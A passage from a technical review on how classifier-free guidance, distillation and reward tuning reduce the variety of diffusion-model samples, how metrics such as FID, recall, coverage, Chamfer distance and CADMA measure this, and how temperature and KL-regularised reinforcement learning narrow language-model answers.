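These results are for 128-pixel ImageNet, where real photographs have an Inception Score of about 166. A guidance weight of 1.3 brings the model's score close to that. At a weight of 2, the score is far above it, and FID is already worse than with no guidance.

### What guidance does to a class with two modes

The usual explanation of guidance, which *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) repeats, is that it samples from a tilted density:

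p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) · [ p(x | c) / p(x) ]^(w − 1)

The ratio in brackets is proportional to the probability that an image *x* belongs to class *c*, so the tilt favours images most typical of the class. The formula describes the push on the sampler at a single noise level. But the sampler passes through many levels, and tilting a distribution before adding noise gives a different result from tilting it afterwards. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that neither of two standard samplers draws from the tilted density.

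Guided samples can differ greatly from the tilted distribution. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) considered two classes that occupy separate intervals on a line. Every point in the wanted interval certainly belongs to its class, so the tilt should change nothing. Yet they proved that strong guidance sends nearly all samples to the end of the interval farthest from the other class. They also showed that strong enough guidance can push samples outside the range of the data, however small the denoiser's error.

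Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived an exact formula for a class with several modes. They represent the unlabelled model by a single bell curve, because such models are much cruder in practice. Suppose a class has 10% of its images in a mode at −3 and 90% in a mode at +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the unlabelled model is a bell curve of the same width at 0. Their result implies that the rare mode's share of the guided samples is

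Φ( √w · Φ⁻¹(0.1) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Guidance weight | Rare mode's share under the tilted density | Rare mode's share in the samples | Median sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.8 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 1.3% | 8.8 |
| 6 | 0.0002% | 0.08% | 17.7 |

In this example, guidance magnifies whatever distinguishes the class, which moves the modes outward to −3w and +3w, although the data have almost nothing beyond 6. It also reduces the share of samples that come from the rare mode. The magnified distribution would need starting noise that is wider by a factor of √w, but the sampler still starts from the ordinary noise, which produces too few of the points far from zero that lead to the rare mode. Guidance therefore includes a kind of truncation here.

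The loss of variety is still much smaller than the tilted density would produce. Pfrommer and colleagues describe the collapse as bounded, and in large image models they found limited drift towards the picture the sampler makes from zero noise.

*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) gives a different one-dimensional example, in which guiding a two-mode class with a weight of 6 made one mode almost disappear. Guidance had pushed the samples off course at the start, when they were mostly noise. Switching it off at high noise levels brought both modes back. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a similar account. Early guidance pulls samples towards the class average, which favours the dominant modes. In the middle of sampling, guidance mostly speeds up their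 movement towards a mode without changing which one they reach, and near the end it packs them more tightly around the mode's centre.

### Why guidance improves pictures at all

Both examples assume perfect denoisers, for which guidance can only do harm. It must therefore help real models by compensating for their errors.

In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) trace these errors to the training objective. Like maximum likelihood, it leads a network of limited size to spread its density too widely, so the network sometimes generates strange images from regions it has learned badly. The unlabelled version has the harder task of covering every class at once, so it spreads its density even more. For EDM2-S, a diffusion model with 280 million parameters, FID on 512-pixel ImageNet was 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without. Moving away from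 the unlabelled version's prediction therefore tends to move a sample towards the data.

A single bell curve is enough to show the effect. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1, the labelled model has learned 1.2, and the unlabelled model has learned 1.5, all with the same centre. Solving the sampling equation gives guided samples a standard deviation of

1.2^w × 1.5^(1 − w)

This is 1.2 without guidance, 0.96 at a weight of 2 and 0.77 at a weight of 3. Moderate guidance nearly removes the blur, but stronger guidance makes the distribution too narrow. Karras and colleagues observe the same overshoot in a two-dimensional example, but say that it doesn't seem to harm the images in practice.

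### Likelihood, FID and the choice of noise levels

After years in which GANs had produced the best images, diffusion models brought back an objective related to likelihood. This doesn't necessarily restore the link between good samples and good density estimation, because the usual objective is not quite likelihood and the images people see don't come from the distribution trained with it.

The training loss is the network's squared error in estimating the noise in a corrupted image, averaged over noise levels. Let λ be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so that a high λ means little noise. Ho and Salimans explain that if training draws λ uniformly, the loss is proportional to a bound on the log-likelihood, apart from terms at the two ends of the range. Developers usually draw λ unevenly because that gives better samples. Ho and Salimans let λ run from −20 to 20 with a density close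 to

sech(λ/2) / 2π

This sampling distribution puts 90% of the training examples at λ between −5 and 5, compared with 25% under uniform sampling. Above λ = 10, the noise is smaller than one grey level if pixel values run from −1 to 1. Only 0.4% of the examples fall in that range, compared with 25% under uniform sampling.

Likelihood depends on these nearly clean images as much as on any others. In the bound, each unit of λ contributes half the squared error at that noise level. Suppose a network's squared error per dimension is 0.01 higher than necessary between λ = 10 and λ = 15. This raises the loss by 0.025 nats, or 0.036 bits, per dimension, which comes to 77 nats for a CIFAR-10 image. In the earlier example, nearly dropping nine modes out of ten raised the loss by about 10 nats. No viewer could see the error, and FID would hardly change, because layout and visible texture take shape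 at higher noise levels. A network of limited size therefore gets its best FID when its capacity is concentrated on the middle noise levels, and its best likelihood when its capacity is spread over the whole range. The two CIFAR-10 models that Esfandiari and colleagues merged fit this pattern, since EDM had a much better FID and VDM a much better likelihood.

Guided samples don't come from the distribution the network was trained to model, but any likelihood a developer reports for the network describes that unguided distribution. In Dhariwal and Nichol's 512-pixel experiment, guidance cut FID by two-thirds without changing the diffusion network, so the better samples can't be evidence of a better density. The practice of measuring one distribution and showing pictures from another is older than diffusion models. In 2019 Kynkäänniemi and colleagues remarked that researchers working on GANs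 and similar models claimed to optimise FID but almost always took their example pictures from a truncated version of the model, often one with a worse FID.

### Attempts to keep the variety

If the useful part of guidance comes from comparing a better model with a worse one, the worse model can use the label too. Karras and colleagues therefore replace the unlabelled model with a smaller, less trained version of the main model that uses the same label, a method they call autoguidance. The two versions should miss or blur the same regions to different degrees, and the sampler amplifies the difference between them. In their two-dimensional example, ordinary guidance emptied whole branches of the distribution, while autoguidance removed the outliers without systematically dropping any part.

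They tested the idea by damaging EDM2-S with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. FID rose from 2.56 to 4.98 at 5% dropout and to 15.00 at 10%. Guiding the 5% version with the 10% version brought FID back to 2.55. This only works if the two models share the same kind of fault. With undamaged models, autoguidance set then-record FIDs of 1.01 on ImageNet at 64 pixels and 1.25 at 512 pixels. Scores this low make a large loss of variety unlikely, but FID doesn't measure recall separately. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) replaces the second model by running the main one twice at each step, once normally and once with dropout.

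A simpler remedy is to guide only at some noise levels. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that guidance at high noise pushes pictures towards a few templates for each prompt, and that guidance at low noise hardly matters, so they used it only at intermediate noise levels. For EDM2-XXL, a larger version with 1.5 billion parameters, FID fell from 1.81 to 1.40 with guidance in 6 of the 32 steps. The best weight rose from 1.2 to 2.0, because stronger guidance did less damage. When they varied the weight from 1 to 4, limiting guidance to these levels improved the trade-off between precision and recall, mainly by raising recall with little change in precision.

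The best interval depends on the metric, however. When DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, replaced Inception in the metric, the best interval moved to higher noise levels and the best weight rose to 2.9.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, offer a reason why constant guidance has such a large effect at high noise. They derived the exact distribution that a deterministic guided sampler produces and found that each step's influence is proportional to the rate at which the noising process adds noise at that step. This rate varies about a hundredfold, so the noisiest steps dominate. Their schedule divides the guidance by this rate and also weakens it at both ends of the process. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, it improved the trade-off between variety and fidelity at high guidance strengths.

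### Distillation and the choice of divergence

Guided sampling is slow because it takes many steps and usually runs the network twice in each. Distillation trains a second model, the student, to produce an image in one or a few steps. One approach is to match the student's distribution *q* to the distribution *p* of the original model, the teacher, which again requires choosing between reverse KL and other divergences.

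Li and Malik had objected that nobody can minimise reverse KL with only a finite training set. A teacher removes much of that difficulty. It estimates how its log-density changes around any noisy image, including new ones, and an auxiliary network can do the same for the student. Training can then move each of the student's samples in the direction

∇ log p(x) − ∇ log q(x)

multiplied by a weight that depends on the divergence and on the ratio r = p(x)/q(x). For a divergence of the form E_q[f(r)], the weight is r² f″(r):

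| Divergence | Weight | Where the student produces 1/100 of the teacher's density | Where it produces 100 times the teacher's density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | r / (2(1 + r)) | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Forward KL | r | 100 | 0.01 |

With reverse KL, a neglected region has little influence on training because few of the student's samples fall there. Forward KL compensates by giving each of those samples a larger weight, but it does little to correct junk samples. It also requires an estimate of *r*, for instance from a discriminator, and large weights on a handful of samples make training noisier. If the student never produces anything near a mode, none of these updates can bring the mode back. Goodfellow's GANs trained on forward KL had the same weakness. If the teacher is guided, even a student that matches it perfectly covers only the sharpened distribution.

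Tuning an image model on a reward sharpens it in a similar way. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the common objective of maximising the average reward minus β times the reverse KL from the tuned model to the original. The optimum is the original distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalised. If two styles are equally common in the original model and have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the higher-reward style gets 73% of the output at β = 0.1 and 99.3% at β = 0.02. The KL penalty acts only on images that the tuned model still generates, so it can't restore a style that has disappeared. Liu and colleagues reward variety within each group of images and add noise to the prompts, which increased diversity by 4% to 81% for the same reward.

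Li and colleagues' method, TMPO, changes the divergence instead. It generates 27 images for a prompt and trains the model to give them probabilities proportional to exp(β × reward), where a larger β now means a sharper target. This amounts to forward KL within the group, but a style that appears in none of the 27 images still has no effect on that update. On the image generator FLUX.1-dev, TMPO's diversity was on average 9.1% higher than that of the best earlier methods.

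### When less variety is acceptable

Someone who wants one good image may lose nothing by using guidance, since some of an unguided model's images are broken. The loss of variety matters more to someone who wants several images to choose from. With the two-mode class above, a set of four unguided images has a 34% chance of including the rare mode. A guidance weight of 3 lowers that chance to 5%, though all four images may look better.

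Wrong proportions can also spoil generated training data, as Alaa and colleagues' test on patient records suggested. Ho and Salimans warned that lost variety could cause harm in deployed systems where the data already underrepresent some groups. Stronger guidance can make those groups even rarer in the generated samples.

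## Testing the metrics: sanity checks and the saturation of FID

Most of the evidence that guidance reduces variety comes from FID, precision and recall, as do most claims of progress in image generation. In 2025 and 2026 several groups tested these metrics, mostly on data for which they knew the right answer.

### Checks with known answers

*Position*, by Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, is the broadest of these audits. It tests six metrics of fidelity and six of diversity. Six of the twelve are the familiar nearest-neighbour precision and recall, density and coverage, and integrated α-precision and β-recall. The other six, from 2023, are attempts to repair the older ones. Symmetric recall is the lower of recall and coverage. Probabilistic recall gives each real point a probability of lying in the model's support, and this probability shrinks as the nearby generated points get farther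 away. Recall cover ignores parts of the data that have very little probability. Each of these three has a counterpart for fidelity.

Räisä and colleagues tested every metric with 15 checks that have 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Some criteria require only that the score behave in broadly the right way, while stricter ones require it to be within 0.05 of a known value, usually 0 or 1. Most checks compare 1,000 real points with 1,000 generated ones. If a check is repeated with different numbers of dimensions, typically 1, 8 and 64, a metric must pass in all of them.

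Two checks, adapted from Naeem and colleagues, test whether metrics detect mode dropping. The data are a mixture of ten Gaussians. In the sequential check, the model loses its modes one at a time until only one is left. In the simultaneous check, nine modes shrink together until they vanish. Fidelity scores should stay level throughout, since everything the model produces still looks like data. Diversity scores should fall by at least 0.2 overall, with a drop of at least 0.1 by halfway through the sequential check or 95% of the way through the simultaneous one.

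| Diversity metric | Sequential dropping | Simultaneous dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | pass | fail |
| Coverage | pass | pass |
| Integrated β-recall | fail | fail |
| Recall cover | fail | pass |
| Symmetric recall | pass | fail |
| Probabilistic recall | pass | pass |

Recall failed the simultaneous check, which matches Naeem and colleagues' finding that it responds late when modes only become rare. Coverage and probabilistic recall passed both checks, but of the two, only coverage met the stricter requirement of a score near 1 for the complete model.

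A third check is called mode collapse, although the model in it drops neither mode. The data are two equal Gaussians of width 1 whose centres are μ apart along every axis. The model is a single Gaussian midway between them, with variance 1 + μ² in every direction. As μ rises from 0 to 5, the model widens to cover both modes and the gap between them, so fidelity should fall. Räisä and colleagues accept two results for diversity: the score may stay level, because the model still covers both modes, or fall by at least 0.2, because the model seldom produces anything near their centres. A metric must give the same result in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. Every fidelity metric passed this check, and every diversity metric failed it.

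A metric can fail this way even when it responds sensibly. For example, in one dimension with μ = 5, the model samples the centre of each mode at about a third of the proper rate. The formula for expected coverage then implies a drop from 0.97 to about 0.86. This change of about 0.11 exceeds the 0.05 limit for counting as level but is too small to count as a fall.

Other failures are harder to excuse. In one check, the real points are spread evenly through a unit cube and the generated points through an identical cube, shifted equally along every axis so that the two cubes share a fifth of their volume. Precision and recall should both be 0.2, but all twelve metrics failed the check. In 64 dimensions, the shift is only 0.025 along each axis, a straight-line distance of 0.2, while two random points in a cube are typically 3.3 apart. The shift is therefore small compared with the distances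 between points, even though 80% of each cube lies outside the other.

All twelve also failed when the two distributions differed by six standard deviations in one dimension and matched in up to 1,000 others. The difference adds 36 to the average squared distance between a real and a generated point, while 1,000 matching dimensions add 2,000. Inception's feature vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so a fault confined to a few of them could go unnoticed.

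Density did best overall, meeting 18 of the 30 criteria. Coverage and recall cover led the diversity metrics with 13 each. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric is suitable for judging whether a model is good, as opposed to which of two models is better. In 64 dimensions, for example, the best attainable integrated α-precision was sometimes about 0.5, a value that indicates poor data in fewer dimensions. Every metric also changed with the size of the dataset, and many were still changing at around 10,000 points. Räisä and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour precision together with probabilistic precision and recall for anyone worried about missing or invented modes.

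The audit excluded precision-recall curves because most researchers report single numbers. It also excluded *TopP&R* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2023) for being too slow. When Räisä and colleagues ran it on 1,000 two-dimensional points, it had not finished after 30 minutes. *TopP&R* estimates the support of each distribution by smoothing the samples into a density and keeping only the region where the density exceeds a threshold for statistical noise, which removes stray points.

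They also answer three objections. The first is that results on toy distributions may not carry over to real data. They reply that only simple distributions have known answers, and that a metric that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on anything more complex. The second is that some checks may be irrelevant or faulty. They reply that a great many checks would have to be removed before any metric passed nearly all the rest, and that this holds even without the mode-collapse check. The third is that a metric can be useful without being perfect. They agree, and don't want reviewers to reject new metrics for failing a few checks. But a real dataset may combine several of the conditions that cause metrics to fail, and any one of them could make the score unreliable.

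The first reply is only partly convincing, because a metric that fails on Gaussians in 64 dimensions is unreliable in general but may still correctly rank the image models people actually compare.

### Why nearest-neighbour balls mislead

*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small two-dimensional example. The real data are the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the origin. The generated set consists of the origin and the five corners of the same pentagon after it is rotated by 36 degrees and scaled by 1.118.

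The two sets have no point in common, but every score is perfect or better. With *k* = 1, each real ball has a radius of 1.18, the length of the pentagon's side. The origin lies in all five real balls. Each outer generated point is 0.66 from its two nearest real corners, so it lies in both of their balls. The generated balls have a radius of 1.12 and together contain every real corner. Precision, recall and coverage are therefore all 1, and density is 15/6, or 2.5. The means and covariances also match, so the Fréchet distance is 0.

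The size of a ball depends on how far apart the samples are, and even 50,000 photographs are far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions. The example of eleven points in a plane is therefore relevant to them, though it proves little by itself.

The scores also depend heavily on *k*. Vashist and colleagues compared 10,000 images from the one-step generator iMeanFlow with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using Inception features. Recall was 0.44 with *k* = 1, 0.70 with *k* = 3 and 0.91 with *k* = 10. When they replaced the generated images with real photographs, recall at *k* = 1 was still only 0.52, so most of iMeanFlow's shortfall from 1 isn't due to missing images. iMeanFlow's coverage was 0.50, 0.88 and 0.97 for *k* = 1, 3 and 5. The formula 1 − 1/2ᵏ predicts the same values for a perfect model, so coverage can't distinguish iMeanFlow from the real distribution in this setting.

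### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues propose to do without balls and report the distances themselves. If f(x) is the feature vector of an image, then

Chamfer fidelity = average over generated images *y* of minₓ ‖f(y) − f(x)‖

Chamfer coverage = average over real images *x* of min_y ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

The minimum runs over the real images in the first formula and over the generated images in the second. Lower is better for both. The two pentagons score 0.72 and 0.66, so the metric distinguishes between them.

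Chamfer coverage closely resembles the loss in Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation, which is the squared distance from each training example to its nearest sample. The only differences are that Chamfer coverage doesn't square the distance and measures it between feature vectors. Ke Li, the new paper's last author, proposed that training method with Malik in 2018, but the paper doesn't cite it. None of the models it compares was trained this way, so the resemblance gave no model an advantage. But anyone who uses Chamfer coverage to evaluate a model trained with that method will be scoring it on something close to its own training loss.

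In a further test, Vashist and colleagues used 50,000 real ImageNet photographs in place of a model's output and changed the mix of classes. The reference set was 10,000 photographs from all 1,000 classes, and they computed recall with *k* = 3.

| Images in the model's place | FID | Recall (higher is better) | Chamfer coverage (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes equally | 0.76 | 0.71 | 10.09 |
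| 100 classes take up 90% of the images | 26.64 | 0.74 | 11.14 |
| 500 classes missing | 7.80 | 0.56 | 11.23 |
| 900 classes missing | 35.46 | 0.36 | 12.99 |

Recall fell when classes were missing but rose slightly when 900 classes had to share a tenth of the images. Chamfer coverage worsened in both cases. Relative to missing classes, FID penalizes rare classes more heavily than Chamfer coverage does. Cutting 900 classes to a ninth of their proper share is about as bad as removing 500 classes by Chamfer coverage, but more than three times as bad by FID.

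Vashist and colleagues used real photographs in place of a model's samples and enlarged the set from 10,000 to 30,000 and then 50,000. Recall hardly changed (0.52, then 0.49, then 0.50), which they consider a flaw, while Chamfer coverage improved from 10.57 to 9.56. Räisä and colleagues instead require a score to stabilize once there are about 1,000 samples. Their requirement seems better suited to judging a model, because drawing more samples doesn't change the model's distribution. Since Chamfer coverage changes with the number of samples, its scores are comparable only between sets of equal size.

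Chamfer distance doesn't fully separate fidelity from diversity either. In another experiment, Vashist and colleagues corrupted 5,000 photographs with increasing noise and compared them with the originals. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 even though the damage was visible. Chamfer fidelity rose from 31.4 to 35.0, as it should, but Chamfer coverage rose by the same amount, although every original still had its own corrupted copy. A model that generates every kind of image slightly badly will therefore also appear to cover less of the data.

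### Matching images one to one

Under ordinary coverage, a single generated image can make many real ones count as covered. *CADMA* lets each generated image count only once:

1. Draw a ball around each real image that reaches its 70th-nearest real neighbour, but make no ball wider than the average.
2. Pair real images with generated images that lie in their balls, using no image twice, and find the largest possible number of pairs.
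3. The score is the share of real images that have a partner.

A standard algorithm finds the largest matching exactly and adds only about 1% to the running time.

For well-separated modes and large samples of equal size, the number of pairs in each mode is limited by whichever set has fewer images there. The score then equals the overlap between the two distributions, which is the middle point (λ = 1) of Sajjadi and colleagues' curve. This was 0.80 for Model A and 0.30 for Model B. Model A covers every mode evenly, and its score is 0.20 below 1 only because of its junk, so the score isn't purely a measure of recall.

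The main test uses a mixture of seven Gaussians. Samples move gradually from six of the modes into the seventh, and the correct score is supposed to fall in a straight line from 1 to 1/7. When the six modes have lost half their samples, the line is at 0.57, while the formula for ordinary coverage with *k* = 5 gives about 0.89. A similar test moves CIFAR-10 photographs from nine classes into the tenth. Two more replace good samples with junk. The table gives the average distance of each metric from the straight line:

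| Metric | Seven Gaussians | CIFAR-10 classes | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.239 | 0.209 |
| Probabilistic recall | 0.255 | 0.080 | 0.174 |
| Recall from *TopP&R* | 0.119 | 0.054 | 0.135 |
| Recall cover | 0.088 | 0.108 | 0.093 |
| Clipped coverage | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| *CADMA* | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.027 |

Clipped coverage (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) is the only close rival to *CADMA*. This variant of coverage calibrates each sample's contribution so that the score falls linearly as the samples get worse. It was slightly more accurate than *CADMA* when junk replaced samples from the Gaussian mixture (0.020 against 0.023).

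The straight line is the overlap between the two distributions, which is what one-to-one matching estimates. *CADMA* starts from a definition of recall that depends only on the model's support, and under that definition the correct score would stay at 1 until the last sample left a mode. The errors therefore measure how well each metric tracks overlap. This is how probabilistic recall could do well in the 2025 audit and badly here, because the audit required its score to fall, but not by an exact amount.

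Because the method works with individual images, it can identify specific omissions. In 25,000 CIFAR-10-style images from StyleGAN-XL, it found too many red cars, too few ostrich-like birds, and no images matching old-style aircraft or roosters.

### FID as a training target

Generative models have improved so much that FID can hardly distinguish their samples from real photographs. Vashist and colleagues computed the FID between random subsets of ImageNet's training photographs and the full training set of about 1.2 million. It was 4.13 with 10,000 photographs, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000. Since all the images are real, these scores reflect sampling error, which is almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of images in the subset.

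The best models in the same paper score 0.39 with 100,000 generated images. Extending the trend to 100,000 photographs gives about 0.42, so by this measure the models are as close to the training set as a random sample from it would be. With the more usual 50,000 images, one of these models scores 0.72.

Its developers reached that figure by training on FID itself. FID is differentiable, but a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images, and a training step can handle only about a thousand. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, keep running averages of the features' mean *m* and of their products *M*, from which the covariance follows:

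m ← 0.999 m + 0.001 m_batch

M ← 0.999 M + 0.001 M_batch

C = M − m mᵀ

The method computes the Fréchet distance from these averages, which cover roughly the last thousand batches, but adjusts the generator only through the images in the current batch. Training needs the mean and covariance of the real features but no real images. For pMF-B, a small one-step generator, this lowered FID from 3.31 to 0.81, whereas computing the distance from the current batch alone raised FID to 3.84. The method also turned JiT-L, a diffusion model that normally takes 50 steps, into a one-step generator with an FID of 0.77.

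Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which none of these models trained on, have an FID of 1.68, and many recent generators score lower. But in a preference study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, the most successful generator still lost to real photographs. The models tuned with several encoders did beat their untuned versions.

The same loss works with other feature spaces, so Yang and colleagues could check whether the model with the best FID was also the best by other measures. They propose a score that uses six encoders. For each one, it divides the generated images' Fréchet distance from the training set by that of the validation photographs, and the score is the average of the six ratios. Real validation photographs score 1 by definition. These are results for pMF-B:

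| Encoders used in training | FID | Six-encoder ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

Yang and colleagues found that training on SigLIP2, an encoder that learned from images and text, more than doubled FID but gave objects better structure. They also deliberately pushed Inception-based scores to an extreme by using a learning rate 100 times the usual rate. The resulting model had an Inception Score of 660, against 232 for real photographs, and an FID of 2.09, but its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts. Its six-encoder ratio was 50.66.

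Yang and colleagues don't present the ratio as definitive. It depends on the choice of encoders, still compares only means and covariances, and, like FID, combines fidelity and diversity.

Training on the Fréchet distance doesn't appear to drop modes. For the largest pMF model, tuning with the three encoders in the last row lowered precision from 0.80 to 0.77 and raised recall from 0.59 to 0.68. Real validation photographs have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66. A gain in recall is plausible because the Fréchet distance compares covariances and so penalises a loss of variance. But the tuned model has higher recall than real photographs, so recall can't show what is still missing.

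In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how a generator can exploit a fixed encoder. They froze pMF-B and searched for a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The best pattern left visible artefacts but lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also tracked the smallest JiT model as it trained on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the ratio for Inception improved by 29.4%, while the ratio for CLIP, an encoder not used in training, worsened by 8.5%.

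Their remedy is to add an encoder that starts as a copy of Inception and keeps changing during training. They alternate between training the encoder to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated features and training the generator to reduce it. This works like a GAN, with the encoder in place of the discriminator. The encoder could increase the distance just by magnifying its features, since multiplying them by *c* multiplies the distance by *c*². Gao and colleagues therefore normalize the features so that the real ones always have mean zero and roughly unit variance in every direction. Without that step, FID for the smallest JiT model rose to 10.69.

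For JiT-L, the changing encoder lowered the six-encoder ratio from 3.24 to 2.01. The ratio also fell from 5.46 to 3.20 over the three encoders that neither version had trained on, so the improvement wasn't confined to the encoders used in training. But by those three encoders, the generated pictures were still about three times as far from the training set as real validation photographs.

### Models that FID and Chamfer distance rank differently

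Vashist and colleagues compared about 30 generators of 256-pixel ImageNet pictures, using 100,000 images from each. They measured Chamfer distance with DINOv2 features, scaled to unit length, and multiplied the results by 100. The table gives some of the results, with lower numbers better in every column:

| Model | FID | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | Chamfer fidelity | Chamfer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
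| JiT-H, tuned on FID (one step) | 0.39 | 124 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Priming-L (one step) | 0.93 | 88 | 60.7 | 54.1 |
| Drifting-L (one step) | 1.24 | 213 | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| iMeanFlow (one step) | 1.48 | 139 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| JiT-H (many steps) | 1.65 | 80 | 56.6 | 52.7 |
| DiT-XL/2 (250 steps) | 1.92 | 109 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 2.09 | 318 | 76.2 | 62.6 |

Drifting-L has a better FID than iMeanFlow, and both iMeanFlow and Priming-L have better FIDs than the older diffusion model DiT-XL/2. Chamfer distance reverses all three comparisons, on both fidelity and coverage. StyleGAN-XL nearly matches DiT-XL/2 on FID but is far behind it on both Chamfer scores. The version of JiT-H tuned on FID has by far the best FID in the table, but its Chamfer scores are worse than those of the original, which takes many more steps. Vashist and colleagues conclude that few-step models still trail the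 best multi-step ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from the encoder rather than the formula. When DINOv2 replaces Inception, the Fréchet distance agrees with Chamfer distance on every pair just mentioned except Priming-L and DiT-XL/2. Those two differ by only 0.3% in Chamfer coverage, and nobody has established whether a viewer would notice a gap that small. Each model also ran at its developers' default settings, including guidance strength, so part of the difference between models may come from how far each one trades variety for quality.

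Recall with the same DINOv2 features gives a stranger ranking. IMM, another few-step generator, scores 0.38 in a single step, while DiT-XL/2 scores 0.35. Yet IMM's FID is 8.11, and its Chamfer coverage is 60.0, against 53.9 for DiT-XL/2. A likely reason is that distorted images can raise recall, as Naeem and colleagues found with StyleGAN.

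## Language models: better single answers, narrower sets of answers

Users usually ask a language model for one answer and judge the model by it, much as viewers judge an image generator by a sheet of samples. But text is easier to evaluate than images in one respect: programs can check many answers in mathematics and coding, so researchers can count what a model misses without relying on distances between feature vectors.

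A language model starts out as a density estimator. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) describes its pretraining on a huge collection of text as minimising forward KL, one token (a word or word-piece) at a time. Like Model A, the resulting base model covers a great deal, but a fair share of its output is wrong or incoherent. Developers then improve single answers by lowering the sampling temperature and by reinforcement learning, both of which can narrow the range of answers.

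### Temperature

Temperature reshapes the model's distribution over the next token:

q_t(x) = q(x)^(1/t) / Σ q(x′)^(1/t)

At temperature *t* = 1 the distribution is unchanged, and as *t* approaches 0 the model comes closer to always picking its most probable token. Suppose two acceptable words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a nonsensical word has 0.1. At *t* = 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The nonsensical word is nearly eliminated, but the second acceptable word also loses about a third of its probability.

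Raising the temperature usually adds little variety for the quality it loses, because a vocabulary contains far more unacceptable tokens than acceptable ones. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, 20 might be acceptable at each step. The model might divide 99.9% of the probability evenly among those 20 and spread the remaining 0.1% over the rest.

| Temperature | Chance of an unacceptable token | Chance that 100 tokens are all acceptable |
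|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.003% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 3 in a million |

Recall collapses along with precision here, since a model that almost never writes acceptable text can't cover much of it. Verine and colleagues proved that in a similar artificial case, recall often rises at first as a higher temperature makes acceptable tokens that the model had underrated more likely, then falls below its value at *t* = 1. They estimated that in competitive programming, about 0.03% of the vocabulary has 90% of the probability at a typical step. When they varied the temperature of Llama 3.1 models from 0.2 to 2 on 165 programming problems, recall improved little or not at all before it declined, and they found the same pattern in story writing.

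Temperature also acts on one token at a time, which differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with "B" 40% of the time, followed by the only possible continuation. At *t* = 0.5, sampling token by token starts with "A" 69% of the time. Applying the same sharpening to whole texts, by squaring the probabilities of all eleven and renormalising, would give "A" 18% of the time.

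### Reward and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward may come from a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, it comes from a program that typically gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting version, q₀, and maximise

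J(q) = E_q[ R(y) ] − β KL(q ‖ q₀)

where *R* is the reward for an answer *y*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse what a perfect optimiser would do with this objective. Let *g* be the reward-tilted distribution that is also the target when developers tune image models on a reward:

g(y) = q₀(y) exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

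Here *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives log q₀(y) = log g(y) − R(y)/β + log Z, and putting this into the penalty gives

KL(q ‖ q₀) = KL(q ‖ g) + E_q[ R(y) ]/β − log Z

When this is multiplied by β and subtracted from the average reward, the two reward terms cancel:

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ g)

The first term doesn't depend on *q*, so maximising reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to the reward-tilted version of the starting model. Pretraining fits the model to human text with forward KL, and this later stage fits it to the tilted distribution with reverse KL.

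### Why the answers narrow

Many researchers blame the narrowing on the direction of the divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue that reverse KL leads a model to concentrate on some high-probability regions of the target and neglect others. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

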